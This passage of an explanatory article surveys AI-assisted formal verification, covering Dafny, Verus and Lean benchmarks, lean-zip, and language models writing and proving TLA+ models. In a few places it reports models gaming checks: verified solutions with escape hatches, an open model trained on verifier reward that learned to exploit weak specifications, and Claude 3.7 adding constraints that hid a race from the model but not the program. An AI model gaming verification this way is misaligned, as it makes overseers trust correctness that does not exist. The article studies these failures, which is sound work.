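```

The agent receives the `requires` and `ensures` lines and writes the body. The two invariants and the termination measure in the body never run.

Dafny checks that the invariants hold on entry, that one pass preserves them, and that they imply the guarantees when the loop stops, so it does not have to trace the loop pass by pass. On entry, `left` equals `stock` and `sold` is 0, and the contract rules out negative inputs, so the invariants hold. A pass begins only if `left` is above 0 and `sold` is below `orders`, so selling one item leaves `left` at 0 or more and `sold` no higher than `orders`. The sale also leaves the sum of `left` and `sold` unchanged. The loop stops when `left` is no longer above 0 or `sold` is no longer below `orders`. Given the first invariant, `left` is then 0 or `sold` equals `orders`, which is the last guarantee.

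The line `decreases left` names a quantity that falls on every pass and cannot fall below zero, so the loop must end. Without a proof that the loop ends, an endless loop would satisfy any contract, because it never returns a wrong answer.

If the agent forgets the invariant `left + sold == stock`, the program still runs the same way, but Dafny rejects it. After the loop, the solver can use only the invariants and the fact that the loop condition is false. It must therefore allow for a shop that had 3 items, received 5 orders, sold 5 and has none left. That never happens when the method runs, but the remaining facts don't rule it out. Much of the work in contract verification is finding missing lines like this one for programs that are already correct.

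Here the agent could almost copy the invariants from the contract. A sorting loop needs an invariant about the part of the list already in order, which the contract doesn't mention. Graph algorithms often need ghost variables, which exist only for the proof, for example to record the nodes a search has visited. When the solver can't prove a step alone, the agent has to state a lemma and prove it separately. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a red-black tree, a search tree that keeps itself balanced. Proving that one local rearrangement preserves the order of the elements is fairly easy, but proving insertion correct requires an argument about the balance of the whole tree.

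### How Dafny, Verus and Lean fail differently

Zhao and colleagues wrote equivalent contracts in Dafny, Verus and Lean for 77 textbook algorithms. One of the algorithms finds the first position in a sorted list whose element is at least some target. In Dafny, the main invariant is that everything before the current position is below the target. The Verus version needs the same invariant, but Rust's machine integers have a different type from the mathematical integers in the proof. The model must convert between them, and one missing conversion can make a proof fail even when its reasoning is right.

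The Lean version replaces the loop with a recursive function. The function takes a position and a proof that all earlier elements are below the target, so the invariant is one of its inputs. Every recursive call must supply a new proof for the next position. The model writes these proofs as tactic scripts, in which it must choose each command and name each library fact it uses.

Zhao and colleagues tracked Gemini 3 Flash's errors over 15 rounds of repair. In Dafny, the model fixed its syntax and type errors within a few rounds and spent the rest on the logic. In Verus, it was still making syntax and type errors at the end. In Lean, it kept citing nonexistent lemmas and often misapplied real ones.

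Lack of training data is only part of the explanation. Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, found about 120,000 Dafny files on GitHub, compared with 400 million in Python, yet models do best in Dafny. Dafny's designers built it for verification, with unbounded integers and no manual memory management, and its solver finds many proof steps that a Lean user has to write out.

### The 2025 benchmark and its successors

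*A benchmark for vericoding* appeared in September 2025 with 12,504 specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. The main success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. A task counted as solved if any of nine language models solved it, so no single model did this well. The Lean rate also excludes about 4,000 tasks with weaker specifications.

The rates don't compare the languages reliably, because the mix of tasks differs between languages and language models translated many of the specifications. The team inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poorly translated.

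Later evaluations changed the tasks, the models and the number of tries all at once. Breen and colleagues translated 250 competition problems into Dafny and built an agent, AxDafny, that keeps notes on its failed attempts. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) reused 423 of the original Lean tasks, chosen for their better specifications. VeriBench's 113 tasks differ in that the model starts from a Python program and writes the Lean specification as well as the code.

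| Study | Tasks | Model | Budget per task | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A benchmark for vericoding* | mostly single functions | best single model in each language | 5 attempts (10 for big-number arithmetic) | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 77 textbook algorithms | Gemini 3 Flash | 15 repair rounds | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| Zhao and colleagues | the same | GPT-5.3 Codex | 8 repair rounds | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
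| Breen and colleagues | 250 competition problems | Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5 | 20 attempts | 56.4% | | |
| Yao | 423 tasks from the first row | GPT-5.4 | 50 model calls | | | 95.0% |

In every row, the checker has to accept the solution, and a filter rejects known ways of cheating. Zhao and colleagues also had a language model judge whether the program used the algorithm the task asked for. The verifier accepted 55.8% of Gemini 3 Flash's Dafny solutions, but only 40.3% passed both the verifier and the judge. Some of the rejected solutions contained escape hatches, and others were correct but used simpler algorithms, such as union-find (which tracks groups of connected items) without the shortcut that makes it fast.

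Breen and colleagues measured how slow verified code can be when its contract doesn't mention speed. They compiled AxDafny's verified programs to Python and ran the original competition tests. Of 52 verified solutions to medium-difficulty problems, six passed, 44 ran out of time and two ran out of memory. None gave a wrong answer. Part of the slowness comes from how Dafny translates sets and maps into Python.

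Zhao and colleagues concluded in early 2026 that vericoding was far from solved. By May, that was out of date for the simpler tasks in the 2025 benchmark, because Yao had reached 95.0% on the 423 chosen from its Lean part.

### Better models or better tools

DafnyBench gives the cleanest evidence that the models themselves improved. In this benchmark, a model must restore the invariants and assertions removed from 782 Dafny programs. With the original prompts, the best result rose from 68% for Claude 3 Opus in 2024 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.1 in 2025. But repeated feedback produced a gain of about the same size on the same benchmark, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 68.5% in a single try and 92.7% inside AxDafny's loop. Some models may have seen the answers, since many of the programs came from public GitHub repositories, but that would help the single try too.

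Yao first tested GPT-5.4 in the original set-up, where a model got five attempts, saw only its last attempt and the error messages, and had no tools. It solved 24.6% of the tasks, only slightly more than GPT-5's 22.5%. Yao then let the model reason before answering, keep the whole conversation, and search Lean's mathematical library. With these changes, GPT-5.4 solved 60.3% of the tasks with ten calls and 95.0% with 50.

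More chances to submit a proof cannot explain the first of these jumps, because GPT-5.4 submitted about three and a half proofs on average in its ten calls, fewer than the five it had before. It used most of its calls to search the library. But Yao made the three changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the search tool. The small gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 probably understates how much the model had improved, because reasoning is a product of training and was off in the earlier run.

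Weaker models gained much less from the same tools. After 50 calls, GPT-5.4-mini had solved 57.0% of the tasks and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 24.6%. The gap between models was wider on the 62 big-number arithmetic tasks, where GPT-5.4 rose from 19.4% to 87.1% between ten and 50 calls, while GPT-5.4-mini rose only from 12.9% to 17.7%. Zhao and colleagues found a similar difference. Gemini 3 Flash nearly tripled its Dafny success rate over 15 rounds of repair, but the open model gpt-oss-120b stopped improving after about three and did at least as well by starting afresh as by repairing.

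So the loop seems to help mainly when the model can use the error messages. More elaborate methods have had mixed results. Yao noticed that GPT-5.4 had solved only 20 of the 62 big-number tasks after 20 calls but 42 after 30, and suspected that it stayed with its first strategy too long. Tree search is meant to prevent this. In Yao's first version, a parent agent proposed several strategies, subagents tried each for up to five turns, and the parent chose a partial proof to build on. With the same 50 calls, this version solved 67.8% of the tasks, compared with 95.0% for the plain loop. A later version, which could resume a subagent's entire conversation, did better than the plain loop on medium-difficulty tasks and used fewer tokens, but did worse on the hardest ones.

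Splitting a proof into smaller goals did help in Tan's (2026) *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*. Adding this step and a proof reviser raised the same model's success on a small Lean set from 46.2% to 69.2%. Tan also showed that weak contracts can badly inflate a score. When training used the Dafny verifier's verdict as the reward, an open model's success rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, partly because it learned to exploit holes in the specifications. After Tan removed the faulty tasks and included the verifier's errors in the model's input during training, success rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

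### Claude Code on CLEVER

The largest jump of all is on *CLEVER*, a 2025 benchmark of 161 Lean problems adapted from a well-known set of small Python exercises. The agent gets a description in English and has four jobs:

1. Write a formal specification.
2. Prove it equivalent to a reference specification that the agent could not see while writing its own.
3. Write the program.
4. Prove that the program meets the reference.

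The best full result on the *CLEVER Leaderboard* is one problem solved out of 161, by Claude 3.7 with a proof-search agent and a 600-second limit.

In May 2026 *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* reported that Claude Code succeeded end to end on 98.1% of the problems with consistent premises. The study has since changed its title and some of its figures. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, all with Lean's error messages and library search. Each run allowed one attempt per task, of up to an hour (four for Kimi, which ran on slower machines). Claude's results depend heavily on what counts as success:

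| What Claude had to achieve | Problems |
|---|---|
| A specification that is a defensible reading of the description | 159 of 161 |
| A proof that its specification is equivalent to the reference | 67 of 161 |
| A program with a proof that it meets the reference | 104 of 161 |
| Both of these proofs, as CLEVER's own rules require | 59 of 161 |
| A defensible specification and a program proved to meet it | 151 of 157 |

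Every row except the third combines two or three runs with different prompts. The 96.2% in the last row replaces the earlier 98.1%. It excludes four problems that nobody could complete as written, two of them because the proof would settle an open mathematical conjecture.

Most of the gap between the rows comes from errors in the benchmark. The study identified 80 faulty reference specifications, and CLEVER's developers reviewed and accepted all of these findings. In an exercise about encrypting a message, for instance, the reference shifts the letters the wrong way and so describes decryption. Such errors keep good answers from counting, but they also let questionable ones count. Of Claude's 104 programs, 34 come with a valid proof that they meet a faulty reference. On the 78 problems with a sound reference and no other defect, Claude proved 70 programs correct and GPT-5.4 proved 72.

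The evidence that the 159 specifications are defensible is weaker than the evidence for the proofs. A fresh session of the same model compared each specification with the reference and judged whether it was a fair reading of the English. The researchers inspected Claude's judgments and found them reliable, but a proof checker cannot confirm them.

Leaked answers probably explain little of the jump. The Python exercises have been public since 2021, and CLEVER appeared before any of the three models. But CLEVER came with only four complete correctness proofs and no equivalence proofs, so there was little to memorise. A model that remembered the references would also have reproduced their errors, whereas Claude rejected half of them. Sosso and colleagues also ran GPT-5.1, whose training data ends before CLEVER's release, on 16 random problems. It succeeded end to end on 11, compared with 15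 for GPT-5.4. The sample is small, but 11 out of 16 is far higher than one out of 161.

The easiness of the tasks explains more of the high scores on CLEVER. Each problem involves a single function, and the two strongest systems score almost the same. Claude's median proof attempt took under seven minutes and cost $1.17. The original evaluation also used a much older model and allowed only ten minutes per problem. *WybeCoder* (2026) corrected CLEVER's faulty specifications and translated its problems into a style with loops and changing variables. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 62.1% of the translated problems, with 16 agents working on each for up to 32 turns.

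### lean-zip

There are fewer results on larger software. Tan built a benchmark from a real cryptography library, and the first results on it were weak. The best-known success at this scale is lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib that Claude wrote for Kim Morrison.

zlib compresses in two stages. It first looks for stretches of bytes that have occurred before and replaces each with a reference, such as "go back 300 bytes and copy 12". It then gives common symbols shorter bit patterns than rare ones. De Moura's account of the project describes a deliberate order of work. Claude started with a plain, readable version, checked it against zlib's existing tests, and only then proved theorems about it. With shortened names, the main theorem is:

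```lean
theorem roundtrip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (h : data.size < 1024 * 1024 * 1024) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

Here `.ok data` means that decompression succeeds and returns the original bytes, and the assumption `h` is the one-gibibyte limit. Larger files may well decompress correctly too, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

This kind of proof needs an invariant much like the one for the batch of orders. At every point during the first stage, expanding the output so far must give back exactly the input read so far. Adding a reference preserves the invariant as long as the bytes it points to equal the bytes it replaces.

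The invariant does not depend on how the compressor finds its references, so an agent can safely optimise that code. It can replace a slow search with a hash table, or accept shorter matches to save time, and then only has to prove again that each reference points to equal bytes. The proof fails even if the new search is wrong for just one input in a billion, an error that a test suite would very likely miss.

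The round-trip theorem alone gives too little protection if the agent may change both halves of the library. The agent could satisfy the theorem with a private format that leaves the library unable to open files made by other software. A stronger method is to keep the slow, readable version as a reference and prove that the fast version returns the same result for every input. Every theorem about the reference version then holds for the fast one by substitution. De Moura describes this as the plan for lean-zip, whose optimised version was still in progress at the time of writing.

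Users need exact equality for the decompressor because it has to read files that other programs made. For the compressor, exact equality is too strict because it would forbid a smaller file that decompresses correctly. The round trip with an unchanged decompressor is a better target there. Neither proof shows that the new code is faster, so the agent has to measure speed. It can then try almost any change and keep the ones that run faster and can still be proved correct. The slow programs that AxDafny proved correct could serve as references for code optimized in the same way.

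## Writing TLA+ models from descriptions and from existing code

A TLA+ model is a separate document from the system it describes, whereas Dafny's verifier checks the method itself. An agent can therefore write a TLA+ model that parses, runs and satisfies every invariant but doesn't match the system it was meant to describe.

The agent may start from prose or from code. A prose description, such as "two clients compete for one item, and the shop must never sell what it does not have", has already dropped most of the detail, and the agent only has to find variables and steps that match it. A codebase contains everything, so the agent has to decide what counts as one step and what to leave out. Here is the shop in Python:

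```python
def buy(client):
    if db.get("stock") > 0:
        log.info("selling to %s", client)
        charge(client)
        db.decrement("stock")
```

Unless the caller of `buy` holds a lock, another client can run between the read and the decrement, so the model needs the two steps `Check` and `Take`. With a lock, the single step `Reserve` is right. These five lines don't show whether the caller holds one, so the agent has to look elsewhere in the codebase.

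The model can drop the logging call, because no property of interest depends on it. It can also drop `charge` if the only question is whether the shop oversells. A model meant to show that nobody pays without getting an item has to keep `charge`, along with the case where the payment fails. Extra variables and steps quickly multiply the states that TLC has to explore, so keeping everything is not a solution.

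Wayne tried Claude 3.7 on work of this kind in June 2025. According to Computer Things' *AI is a gamechanger for TLA+ users* (2025), the agent was already good at fixing syntax errors, explaining counterexamples of more than 20 steps and filling in `UNCHANGED` lines, but poor at recognising abstraction. It tried to make `pc` part of the program's data when translating TLA+ to Python. When translating Python to TLA+, it often tried to reproduce a `sleep` call in the model, though the pause could simply be a separate action.

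### From a description

A group at Loyola University Chicago measured how well language models write TLA+ from prose descriptions in four 2026 papers. In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) collected 205 human-written specifications and had 30 language models recreate 26 of them from the comments in the original files. The parser accepted 26.6% of the results, and TLC accepted 8.6%.

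Both figures are averages over 25 open-weight language models, not the best model's scores. Each figure is for whichever of four prompting methods gave the highest average. Some language models did much better. GPT-5 wrote 26 TLA+ models, all of which parsed and seven of which passed TLC. The 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote 14 that passed TLC, while the 70-billion version wrote none.

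Under three of the four prompting methods, no open-weight model ever passed TLC. Nearly all of those failures came from problems in the test set-up, such as TLC failing to find an imported module, so they are weak evidence about the language models' ability. The parse errors are more informative. Some came from using notation from other languages, such as semicolons at the ends of lines, Markdown backticks, or ∧ where the parser expected `/\`.

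*TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) used a larger collection and tested six language models on 100 specifications. For each specification, the model got a description and one attempt, without access to the parser or TLC. The grader ran TLC on the answer with the original specification's configuration file. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 16% of the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro 10% and GPT-5 4%. None of the three open-weight models passed more than 1%. Across the three stronger models, the pass rate was 25% on basic specifications and 2% on all the others.

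The configuration file makes this test stricter than it looks, because it lists what TLC should check by name, for instance `INVARIANT NoOversell`. If a language model describes the shop perfectly but calls the invariant `StockNeverNegative`, TLC can't find `NoOversell` and the answer fails. Such mismatches accounted for 64% of the stronger language models' failures. One TLA+ model of a clock failed partly because its main formula was called `Spec` and the file used `HC`. When the prompt included the required names, Opus 4.5's score rose from 16% to 26%. The grader also left TLC's deadlock check on. A correct model of the shop stops when the item is sold, so it would fail unless the configuration file switched the check off.

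The test is also too lenient. Of the 30 answers that passed, nine never left their initial state, and another nine checked only a type invariant, a statement such as "the stock is an integer". The remaining 12, out of 300 answers in total, left their initial state and checked more than a type invariant.

Bisharat and colleagues also give a lower figure of 1.7%, which deserves little weight. They replaced the checked invariant with `TRUE` and counted a pass only if TLC then reported a failure. But a model that satisfied its invariant also satisfies `TRUE`, so TLC should report a failure only where the module also uses the invariant for something else.

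All of these specifications are public, so a language model may have seen them in training. *ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari et al., 2026) tested for this by randomly renaming the identifiers in 111 of the tasks, using TLC to confirm that the original specifications still worked with the new names. Claude Opus 4.8's score dropped from 28.3% to 18.2% after the renaming. Researchers usually read such a drop as a sign of memorisation.

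Most of this drop came from the same naming problem. In 78 of the 111 tasks, the configuration file required at least one name that was not in the description. A language model can often guess `TypeOK` because it is the conventional name for a type invariant in TLA+. After the renaming, the model had to guess `Octvcq` instead. Opus 4.8's success rate on these 78 tasks fell from 11.3% to zero.

Bisharat and colleagues therefore regraded the same answers by behaviour. Their grader pairs the answer's variables with the original's. TLC then checks that the answer refines the original and that the original satisfies the answer's initial condition and step rules. Without the second check, a model that never changes state could pass. On the 90 tasks that this grader could handle, Opus 4.8 scored 38.4% with the original names and 35.3% with the new ones, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5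 scored 10.9% with both sets of names.

To measure the effect of memory directly, they fine-tuned two copies of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, each on a different half of the tasks. Training on a task raised a copy's success on it by 7.6 percentage points. But renaming also lowered success by 4.9 points on tasks that the copy had never seen. Random names seem to be harder to work with, at least for this model, so a drop after renaming doesn't prove that a language model memorised anything.

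The fourth paper, *TLA-Prover* (Spencer, Bisharat and colleagues, 2026), tried to improve the score by training a 20-billion-parameter language model, first on verified specifications and then by reinforcement learning. The model wrote several answers to each task, TLC's verdict served as the reward, and rejected answers became repair exercises. The trained model solved nine of 30 held-out problems. To rule out empty properties, the grader slightly altered each checked property and required TLC to find a violation, which is a much better check than substituting `TRUE`. All nine answers passed. Spencer and colleagues describe this result as about 3.5 times the earlier baseline of 8.6%, but that baseline averages 25 other models on a different set of problems.

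| Test | Language model | Tasks | Parser accepts | TLC accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* | DeepSeek-R1 8B | 26 | 57.7% | 53.8% |
| the same | GPT-5 | 26 | 100% | 26.9% |
| *TLA+-Bench* | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 87% | 16% |
| the same | GPT-5 | 100 | 89% | 4% |
| *ALIAS*, original names, graded by name | Claude Opus 4.8 | 111 | 80.4% | 28.3% |
| the same | GPT-5 | 111 | 66.1% | 9.2% |
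| *TLA-Prover* | TLA-Prover | 30 | | 30% |

GPT-5's three scores show how much the result depends on the test. The rise from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8 is also partly due to ALIAS being easier than TLA+-Bench. At least 11 of the 111 tasks in ALIAS must be trivial specifications with a single reachable state, because TLA+-Bench removed these from the same collection and had only 100 specifications of this type left. ALIAS also accepts the main formula under any name.

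All of these scores are for drafts that the language model could not revise after seeing TLC's output. They probably understate what a coding agent can do, judging by how much retries and library search helped GPT-5.4 in Yao's Lean experiments. Most of the language models in the table also date from 2025.

### From code

The SysMoBench benchmark's developers asked Claude for a TLA+ model of part of etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several computers and uses Raft, a published protocol, to make them agree on one sequence of commands. Claude's model passed the syntax check, ran in TLC and looked polished. But the developers wrote in 2026 for SIGOPS, a professional group for operating-systems researchers, that it was the model from the appendix of the Raft paper and had very little to do with etcd.

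SysMoBench is designed to catch this. It contains eleven real systems, ranging from simple locks in the operating system Asterinas to etcd and the leader election in ZooKeeper, a service that other distributed systems use to coordinate. Each TLA+ model goes through four phases. The developers reran the benchmark in 2026 with eleven newer language models:

| Phase | Requirement | Scores in the 2026 rerun |
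|---|---|---|
| Syntax | The parser accepts the model | most near 100% |
| Execution | TLC runs it without errors | 30% to 92% |
| Conformance | The model allows the steps recorded from the real system | about 46% on average |
| Invariants | The model satisfies the system's main safety and liveness properties | 16% to 81%, about 41% on average |

For the conformance phase, the benchmark splits recorded runs into single steps, each with the state before, the action and the state after. TLC then checks whether the TLA+ model's version of the action can make the same step. The invariants that the TLA+ model must satisfy come from a fixed template rather than from the language model being tested. Another language model adapts the template to the variables of each TLA+ model.

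Each of the last two phases catches errors that the other misses. A model that allowed every conceivable step would conform to any recording, but it would break the invariants. The textbook Raft model satisfies the protocol's invariants, but etcd's recorded steps don't fit it.

A model of ZooKeeper's leader election by Claude Sonnet shows both kinds of wrong choice that the Python shop invites. The first concerns data. In the real code, each server remembers the latest vote from every other server, and a new vote overwrites the old one. Sonnet instead wrote the update as a set that only grows:

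```
recvVotes' = recvVotes \cup {newVote}
```

If a server votes for one candidate and later for another, ZooKeeper stores only one of the votes, while the model stores both. When the model then counts votes to find a majority, it can enter states that ZooKeeper never reaches. The model's approach probably comes from formal methods textbooks, where collecting all votes as evidence is a common pattern.

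The second mistake was to merge two steps into one. Each message carries the number of its election round. When a ZooKeeper server in round 1 receives a message from round 2, it first moves up to round 2 and then processes the message. Sonnet wrote this as a single action with the condition `m.electionEpoch <= logicalClock[s]`, which allows the action only if the message is not from a later round. The server in the model therefore can't process the round 2 message, although real servers encounter this situation in every election. A parser can't catch either mistake, because both are valid TLA+.

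Scores depend heavily on the system being modeled. Nearly every language model did well on the Asterinas locks. On etcd and three other distributed systems, some language models never produced a TLA+ model that TLC could run, and the rest mostly scored between 10% and 50% on conformance and invariants. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 25% overall on two of these systems, RedisRaft and CURP. Gemini 3.1 had the best score on invariants, 81%.

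These results are still a clear improvement on the first round in 2025, which tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Given etcd's source code and a description of the task, only Sonnet 4 wrote a TLA+ model that parsed, and its conformance score was below 8%. The prompt listed which actions to include and which parts of etcd to ignore, such as snapshots and membership changes, and the developers had already cut the source code to 2,159 lines, so the language models didn't have to make many of the choices that make this task hard.

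Coding agents have since beaten all of these scores. SysMoBench's developers found that agents such as Claude Code and Codex can independently read a repository, decide what to model and finish the work. The developers' own agent, Specula, gets full marks for conformance and invariants on every current task.

Specula began as something more modest. As Bisharat and colleagues recount, it won a 2025 competition by the TLA+ Foundation, and its Raft model then still took about an hour and a half of manual work. The version in *Specula* (2026), from July, runs on general coding agents and mostly adds tools:

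- The parser and TLC, plus an analyser that tests whether every action properly accounts for every variable. A missing `UNCHANGED stock` is the kind of error it looks for.
- A library for recording what the real program does. The agent itself decides where in the code to insert the recording calls, then builds the program and runs its tests.
- An inspector and a debugger for comparing recorded runs with the model. A recording can have thousands of lines, too many for the agent to read in full each time.

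Recording events can change the timing of a concurrent program, because its threads have to take turns writing to the log. For such programs, Specula records only the interval in which each thread's operation took place, then searches for an order of events that fits all the intervals.

With these tools the agent can check whether the TLA+ model describes this particular system, which the prose benchmarks do not check, and revise the model until it fits the recordings. That is probably the main reason for the gap between 46% and full marks, though the developers have not separated the effect of the tools from that of better language models.

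Full marks don't mean that the models are complete, though. Specula checks its models against recorded runs, and SysMoBench grades conformance in much the same way, so the agent develops its models against nearly the same test that grades them. More importantly, a recording tests only the code that ran. In one SysMoBench run, no recording included the Asterinas operation `AcquireUpReadLock`, so that part of the model went untested. Some comparisons are also coarse: the benchmark may reduce a server's log to its length and last term number, which is not enough to check a step that depends on an entry in the middle.

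### Finding bugs is easier than ruling them out

In September 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, posted about existing code, the company's Claude Agent SDK. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports that a couple of short prompts asking Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise the code led to 16 pull requests fixing bugs and race conditions. Anthropic makes Opus 5.5, so this is a company's account of its own product. But Tolmach and Klaus, who work at a formal verification company, accept that the bugs are real and call the result good news.

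In 2025, according to Computer Things, Cheng Huang wrote that Microsoft's Azure had used language models to derive a TLA+ specification from an existing codebase and had found a production bug with it. Huang, who had written TLA+ by hand for a decade, thought the generated specification rivalled human work.

None of this shows that the remaining code is correct, because a model can be wrong in two ways and only one is likely to be noticed. Suppose the shop's code holds a lock, but the agent overlooks it and writes `Check` and `Take` as separate steps. TLC reports a race between the two clients, and a developer wastes an hour trying to reproduce it before finding the lock. If there is no lock but the agent writes `Reserve`, TLC finds nothing wrong, the shop goes on overselling, and nobody has a reason to look for the race.

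A reported bug can be useful even when the model is poor, because someone can check it against the real program. When checking finds no bugs, that result is only as reliable as the model. The number of bugs found doesn't help much in judging how many were missed, since 16 fixes could mean that the agent caught nearly everything or that the program had many bugs.

An agent can also hide a bug while repairing a model. When TLC found a race in Wayne's 2025 trial, Claude 3.7 sometimes proposed a constraint that simply ruled out the race. In the shop example, this would be the extra condition in `Check` that stands for a lock. If the program has no lock, that condition removes the bug from the model but not from the program. The agent has to model the mechanism that prevents the race, and somebody has to make sure that the mechanism exists in the code.

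Tolmach and Klaus likewise point out that, for larger systems, a model Claude writes after reading TypeScript is Claude's interpretation of the code. Claude may omit an error path or assume that a callback never calls back into the function that triggered it, and no proof about the model would reveal either mistake. To verify a concurrent queue, for example, somebody must first decide which operations are atomic, whether memory allocation can fail and what "correct" means. An agent that gets only a short prompt makes these decisions itself, often without mentioning them.

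For proofs about an implementation, Tolmach and Klaus would rather have a conventional program translate the code into the formal language by fixed rules. Such a translator can have bugs too, but fixing one rule corrects every translation that uses it, whereas people have to find a language model's errors one output at a time. If both languages are defined precisely enough, people can also prove the translator correct, as they did for the C compiler CompCert.

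Differential fuzzing is an alternative that takes less work when the model can run, as a Lean function can. It feeds the same generated inputs to the model and the original program and compares the results. This would find an omitted error path if an input triggered it. It is less useful for race conditions, where the timing can differ even when the input is the same.

Translating every line would also defeat the purpose of an abstract TLA+ model, which is supposed to leave out detail. Such a model needs a refinement proof, or at least a comparison with recorded runs, and Tolmach and Klaus observe that automatic formalisation tends to skip this step. Some teams do include it. Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026), which Wayne co-wrote, describes using trace validation to connect AI-assisted models of the etcd and HashiCorp Raft libraries to the software.

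## From checking small models to proving temporal properties

If TLC checks a TLA+ model with only a few clients, servers and messages, it can miss bugs that appear only with more, even when the model matches the software perfectly. A proof can cover any number of them, and in 2026 language models began to write such proofs, often for a few dollars each.

### How the states multiply

In the original two-step shop, TLC can reach every combination of `"check"`, `"take"` and `"done"`, so *N* clients give 3<sup>N</sup> states. That is 9 states for two clients, 59,049 for ten and about 3.5 billion for twenty. The one-step version has only 21 states with twenty clients, because either nobody has bought the item or one of the twenty has.

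Messages make the number of states grow even faster. Suppose each server in an election can send one vote to every other server. Each possible message has either been sent or not, so every extra message can double the number of states. Three servers have six possible messages and up to 64 combinations. Five servers have 20 messages and about a million combinations, and seven have 42 messages and over four trillion. The protocol's rules exclude some of these combinations, but each one that remains can occur with different values of the servers' own variables, which adds more states.

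Kuppe (2018), in *State Space Explosion*, gave measurements for a TLA+ model of a lock from the Linux kernel:

| Processes | Distinct states | TLC's running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 second |
| 2 | about 10,000 | about 30 seconds |
| 3 | about 36 million | about 6 minutes |
| 4 | more than 12 billion | days |

The last run used a 32-core machine and treated interchangeable processes as the same.

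TLC can check some models with millions of states quickly. *TraceFix* (2026) used it to check protocols that coordinate teams of agents, and every check finished within a minute, including one with seven agents and 7.7 million states. Models of large production systems can take much longer. According to *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024), TLC could not finish checking ZooKeeper's official system specification in ten days. The check was limited to three nodes, three transactions, and at most three crashes and three network partitions, and the specification already leaves out the code's multithreading.

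The usual response is to shrink the problem. Learn TLA+'s *Optimizing Model Checking* has a small example with three workers and 8.2 million distinct states. Limiting TLC's search depth removes about 97% of the work, which is useful for quick experiments. But TLC then misses any bug that takes more steps than the limit to reach, and subtle bugs in distributed systems often take many steps.

A smaller configuration can hide a bug too. *TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a MongoDB specification in TLA+ that was supposed to guarantee that each transaction sees the database as it stood at one moment. Instead, the specification let one transaction go through two routers that read the data as of different times. MongoDB's configuration for the model checker had only one router, so the checker could not have found the error. An agent found it while Cheng and colleagues were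 preparing the specification for a proof.

Apalache, another checker for TLA+, turns a bounded number of steps into formulas for an SMT solver instead of listing states one by one. This works better with large ranges of values, but the check still covers only that number of steps. Konnov (2026) points out in *Who checks the model checkers?* that both tools can also be wrong.

### Strengthening an invariant

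The property people care about is often true but too weak for a proof by induction. Suppose a programmer repairs the two-step shop with a lock, which adds a condition to `Check`:

```
Check(c) == /\ pc[c] = "check"
            /\ stock > 0
            /\ \A d \in Clients : pc[d] # "take"
            /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![c] = "take"]
            /\ UNCHANGED stock
```

The symbol `\A` means "for all" and `#` means "is not equal to". `Take` is unchanged. The stock can no longer fall below zero, but the invariant `stock >= 0` is still not inductive, because a step from a state that satisfies it can still break it. As in the version without a lock, the invariant allows a state where the stock is 0 and a client is about to take, even though the shop can no longer reach that state.

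The obvious repair is to add that the stock is above zero whenever a client is about to take. That isn't enough either. With a stock of 1 and both clients about to take, *a*'s step leaves a stock of 0 while *b* is still about to take, which breaks the new clause. The lock prevents this state as well, so the invariant has to include the fact that at most one client is ever about to take:

```
Inv == /\ stock >= 0
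       /\ \A c \in Clients : pc[c] = "take" => stock > 0
       /\ \A c, d \in Clients :
            (pc[c] = "take" /\ pc[d] = "take") => c = d
```

Now the induction works. `Check` happens only when the stock is above zero and nobody else is about to take, so all three clauses hold afterwards. `Take` starts with a stock of at least 1 and so ends with at least 0, and since the only client about to take has just done so, the other two clauses hold trivially. The argument covers any number of clients and any starting stock. (A full TLA+ proof also needs a clause that the stock is an integer, because TLA+ has no types and a stock of 0.5 would slip through.)

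Cheng and colleagues tell their agents to run a model checker with the proposed invariant as the model's initial condition. The checker then starts from every state that satisfies the invariant, including unreachable ones, and reports any from which a single step breaks it. The agent adds a clause to the invariant to exclude the reported state and tries again.

Their Raft example follows the same pattern on a larger scale. The property to prove is that no two servers lead in the same term. An agent strengthened it with two facts about voting. Every leader has votes from a quorum, a group of servers large enough that any two such groups overlap, and no server votes for two candidates in one term. Two leaders in the same term would therefore share a voter. Since that voter voted for only one candidate, the two leaders must be the same server.

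Once somebody has found the invariant, the rest of the proof is mostly long and tedious work. *Towards Autonomous Protocol Proofs* (2026) describes giving Claude Opus 4.6 a 12-part invariant for an abstract version of Raft. The model wrote the proofs for TLAPS, the TLA+ proof system, which breaks a proof into small obligations and sends them to automatic provers. Each part took at most 30 to 40 minutes of agent time and little or no human help, and the file grew from 296 lines to about 1,720. The author estimates that this would previously have taken a very good master's or PhD student months. Raft is an easy case in one respect, because many explanations and proofs of it are on the web.

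### Why liveness needs fairness

No invariant can show that the shop ever sells its item, because a shop that stutters forever satisfies every invariant that holds at the start. A liveness proof therefore has to use the fairness assumptions.

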